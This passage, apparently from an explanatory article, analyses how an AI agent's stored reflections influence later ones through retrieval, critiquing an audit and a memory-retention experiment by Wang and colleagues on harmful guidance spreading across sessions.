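| Second generation | About 18 of 60 | The same 18 |
| Third generation | About 18 of 60 | Nearly all 60 |

A first-generation reflection has a 29% chance of being a parent of any one second-generation reflection. A third-generation reflection has about 18 parents, so the chance that none of them descends from a given first-generation reflection is about 0.2%. "Refund late parcels at once" would therefore be an ancestor of almost every third-generation reflection, including one about gift wrapping. Real searches favour similar topics, so ancestry spreads more slowly from refunds to gift wrapping, but not among reflections about refunds.

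Nearly everything is an ancestor, so being one is hardly evidence of influence. A reflection's absence from the tree is more informative, but the sets don't record old episodes that the agent recalled directly, which can also carry influence. An investigator would have to add those episodes before ruling a reflection out.

Wang and colleagues used parent sets to test whether harmful reflections tend to have harmful descendants. They flagged a reflection if tasks that recalled it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, reflections with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 points.

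Wang and colleagues rightly call this audit descriptive. A hard group of tasks could lower the success rates of both parent and descendant, a confound that affects any score based on retrieval logs. Large parent sets also make comparison difficult. If a fifth of all reflections were flagged at random, 98% of reflections with 18 parents would have at least one flagged parent, leaving almost nothing to compare them with. Wang and colleagues list set size among the factors they didn't control for and don't report how many reflections were in each group.

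When making repairs, a developer can use the sets as a list of places to look. Deleting "Refund late parcels at once" doesn't remove the conversations it influenced or the reflections written from those conversations, but the developer can use the tree to find and review both.

Measuring the total effect across sessions would require deleting the reflection, rerunning the conversations it could have affected, and writing new reflections from them. A third-generation reflection in the example draws on about 76 conversations. Retrieval logs narrow these to about nine in which the agent recalled the deleted reflection or one that changed as a result, provided that searches return the new reflections wherever they returned the old ones. At 20 steps per conversation, generating 100 versions of that history would take 18,000 model calls, not counting replays of the disputed refund.

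Wang and colleagues also ran a less demanding experiment to measure the effect of keeping reflections. Over ten rounds of tasks, their agents wrote guidance from past episodes and used it for the task at hand. One version then discarded the guidance, and the other stored it for later tasks. The version that discarded it had success rates 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points higher across the four settings. This is better evidence of harm across sessions than the audit, because the experimenters controlled whether the guidance was kept. It doesn't show whether the harm came from errors that reproduced themselves or from agents recalling the same poor advice again, or which reflections were responsible.
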